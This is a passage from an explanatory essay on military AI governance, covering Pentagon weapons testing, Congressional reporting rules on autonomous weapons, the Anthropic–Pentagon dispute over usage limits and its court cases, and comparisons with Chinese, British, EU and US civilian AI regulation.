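There is a good case for faster testing. Image-recognition software works better when engineers retrain it on recent footage from the war, but Wood and Hamilton point out that testing one version can take longer than developing the next. If testers find a fault only at the end, the developer may have to correct every later version too. Delay is also dangerous when troops are under attack. In November 2026, Hegseth issued guidance to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

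None of this requires a smaller testing office. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, made 13 recommendations for getting weapons to troops sooner by modernising how the Pentagon tests them. Wood and Hamilton suggest placing legal and military advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development. But companies could ignore the advisers, and careless companies probably would. Wood and Hamilton also doubt that cutting bureaucracy can solve the underlying problem, because a small change in training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect. Someone therefore has to test each new version, which probably takes more testers.

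The cuts are easiest to defend for cheap drones, but they apply to the whole office, including its work on complicated weapons whose faults may not show up in a short trial. They also leave more of the judgement to the services that want the weapons, which is the problem Congress created the office to solve.

No published evidence yet links the cuts to a weapon's failure, but another GAO report, from October 2026, suggests that the Pentagon needs more checking. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that weapons and other AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The projects GAO surveyed included systems for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage.

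### What Congress can see and do

Congress has asked for more information about autonomous weapons in each of its last three annual defence acts. The Pentagon has to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. Until the end of 2029, it also has to report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The 2026 act requires it to tell the committees about any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons and how long the waiver should last. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon does not have to tell them if a waiver runs past its expected end.

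Under these rules, Congress is informed but has no veto. It can refuse money or legislation, but the Pentagon may be able to act anyway. For example, the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command needs new legislation, but if Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to a memo of 30 November quoted in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

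Congress also moves slowly when it does set rules. The 2026 act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule for deploying new commercial models, the Pentagon could adopt two years' worth of them before the first assessments are due. The requirement covers only systems in operational use with at least 500 users a year, so it may miss a powerful system used by a small team.

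Both chambers of Congress have drafted laws on autonomous weapons policy for 2027. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying the people responsible for each use of force. A summary from the House Armed Services Committee also lists a programme for reporting AI incidents and a plan for deploying AI models faster. The Senate version is much more detailed. Horowitz and Kahn object in a Council on Foreign Relations article that its dozens of pages regulate the Pentagon at a "micro-level" and that confusion about autonomy is influencing policy. Detailed laws can become outdated, but a future defence secretary can't cancel a law as easily as a directive. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to reconsider them.

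### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also try to set limits. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its two limits. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercive actions against a prominent American technology company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended mainly for suppliers that could let an enemy sabotage or spy on American systems.

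The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. It orders national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, prevent its use or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. This is plausible, but the text refers to a repeated pattern of conduct, not a single request for limits.

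Anthropic challenged the designations in court. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

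The government has serious reasons for its position. Commanders need to know that their software will work during an operation, even if the supplier objects to it. Voters can remove a president but not a company's executives, so there is a democratic case for letting elected officials decide how to use lawful weapons. Ending Anthropic's contract might not have ended the government's dependence on Claude, because other contractors, such as Palantir, had built it into their products.

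These reasons justify changing suppliers better than they justify the designation. A company that openly states its conditions before signing is not much like a saboteur, and the Pentagon could have declined to buy from it. The democratic argument also assumes that Congress and the courts can find out what the military does with AI, which secrecy often prevents.

The disagreement was partly about definitions. Horowitz and Kahn say that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, meant something different by "fully autonomous weapons" from what the Pentagon means by "autonomous weapon systems", a category that includes some decades-old defences. If they are also right that large language models have no clear use inside weapons yet, Anthropic's limit on weapons would have barely restricted the Pentagon in 2026, and the two sides were mainly fighting over who gets to set such limits.

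So far, the case suggests that a single supplier can delay the military but not stop it. Anthropic had some leverage while the Pentagon lacked a quick replacement for Claude, but its competitors had Pentagon contracts too, just as Palantir had been ready to replace Google on Project Maven. Suppliers would have more power if they all insisted on the same limits, but each could gain business by accepting terms that another refuses. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download has even less control, because an army can run the model without its permission.

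The dispute began with a change in American contract policy, not with a Chinese weapon or announcement, although rivalry with other states was part of the government's justification.

### Other armed forces

China is a party to the 1977 treaty, so it has a legal duty to review new weapons. It publishes little about how it conducts these reviews, and no Chinese counterpart to the Pentagon's directive is public. The Communist Party controls the armed forces directly, and no independent legislature or court checks them. A Chinese company in Anthropic's position would therefore have little hope of challenging the army in court.

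Chinese commanders may still face some restraint. The party wants firm control over its forces, so it has reason to be wary of weapons that act unpredictably. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), another CSET study, by Sam Bresnick, found that Chinese defence experts worried about whether AI systems were reliable enough for war. Such worries could slow adoption, but outsiders can't tell how often they lead anyone to delay or reject a weapon.

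Britain is also a party to the treaty and is easier to examine. In November 2024 its defence ministry published a directive on dependable AI that makes named senior officers responsible for how each part of the organisation uses the technology. As in the United States, the ministry mostly checks itself. The directive shows that other armed forces have adopted written controls, but not how well they work in war.

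### Does civilian law keep up?

The EU's AI Act is a broad law on civilian AI. It exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because national security is the responsibility of member states. A company that sells the same system to an army and a hospital must still follow the Act when it supplies the hospital.

The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, including many that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or form part of medical devices. Developers have to manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had argued that the technical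 standards were not ready and that companies needed relief, which suggests that worries about competition can loosen civilian rules too.

The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of people, with effect from 2 December 2026. Like blinding lasers, these apps disgusted many people and had few defenders, so a narrow ban was easier to agree on than broad duties for useful products.

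The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, while Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

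States have acted sooner. California and New York require developers of frontier models to report on safety. MeriTalk reports that Congress omitted a proposal to override state AI laws from the 2026 defence act. Older civilian rules also apply, including medical-device approval and the liability that makes doctors cautious about AI.

The wait between deciding on a rule and applying it varies widely for both kinds of AI:

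| Rule | Decision | Start date or deadline | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules for public generative AI services | July 2023 | August 2023 | 1 month |
| Update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy | June 2026 | September 2026 | 3 months |
| EU ban on nudification apps | July 2026 | December 2026 | 4 months |
| Assessment of the Pentagon's major AI systems | December 2025 | January 2028 | 2 years |
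| EU duties for high-risk systems | August 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 3⅓ and 4 years |

The governance lag is longer than these waits because it starts when people begin to use the technology. Employers were screening job applicants with machine learning in the 2010s, so the European lag for that use will probably be around ten years or more. That is similar to the twelve and a half years that diplomats have spent discussing autonomous weapons. But China's rules for chatbots came into force less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, so civilian regulation can be fast where a government has few opponents to persuade.

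Late rules are therefore weak evidence that military AI differs from civilian AI. The two differ more in who can enforce the rules. A civilian company may have to answer to outsiders such as a regulator, a customer's lawyer or a judge. The Pentagon writes its own directive, grants waivers from it and usually investigates its own mistakes. It can change its rules in months without a vote in Congress, which makes them easier to update but also easier to weaken.
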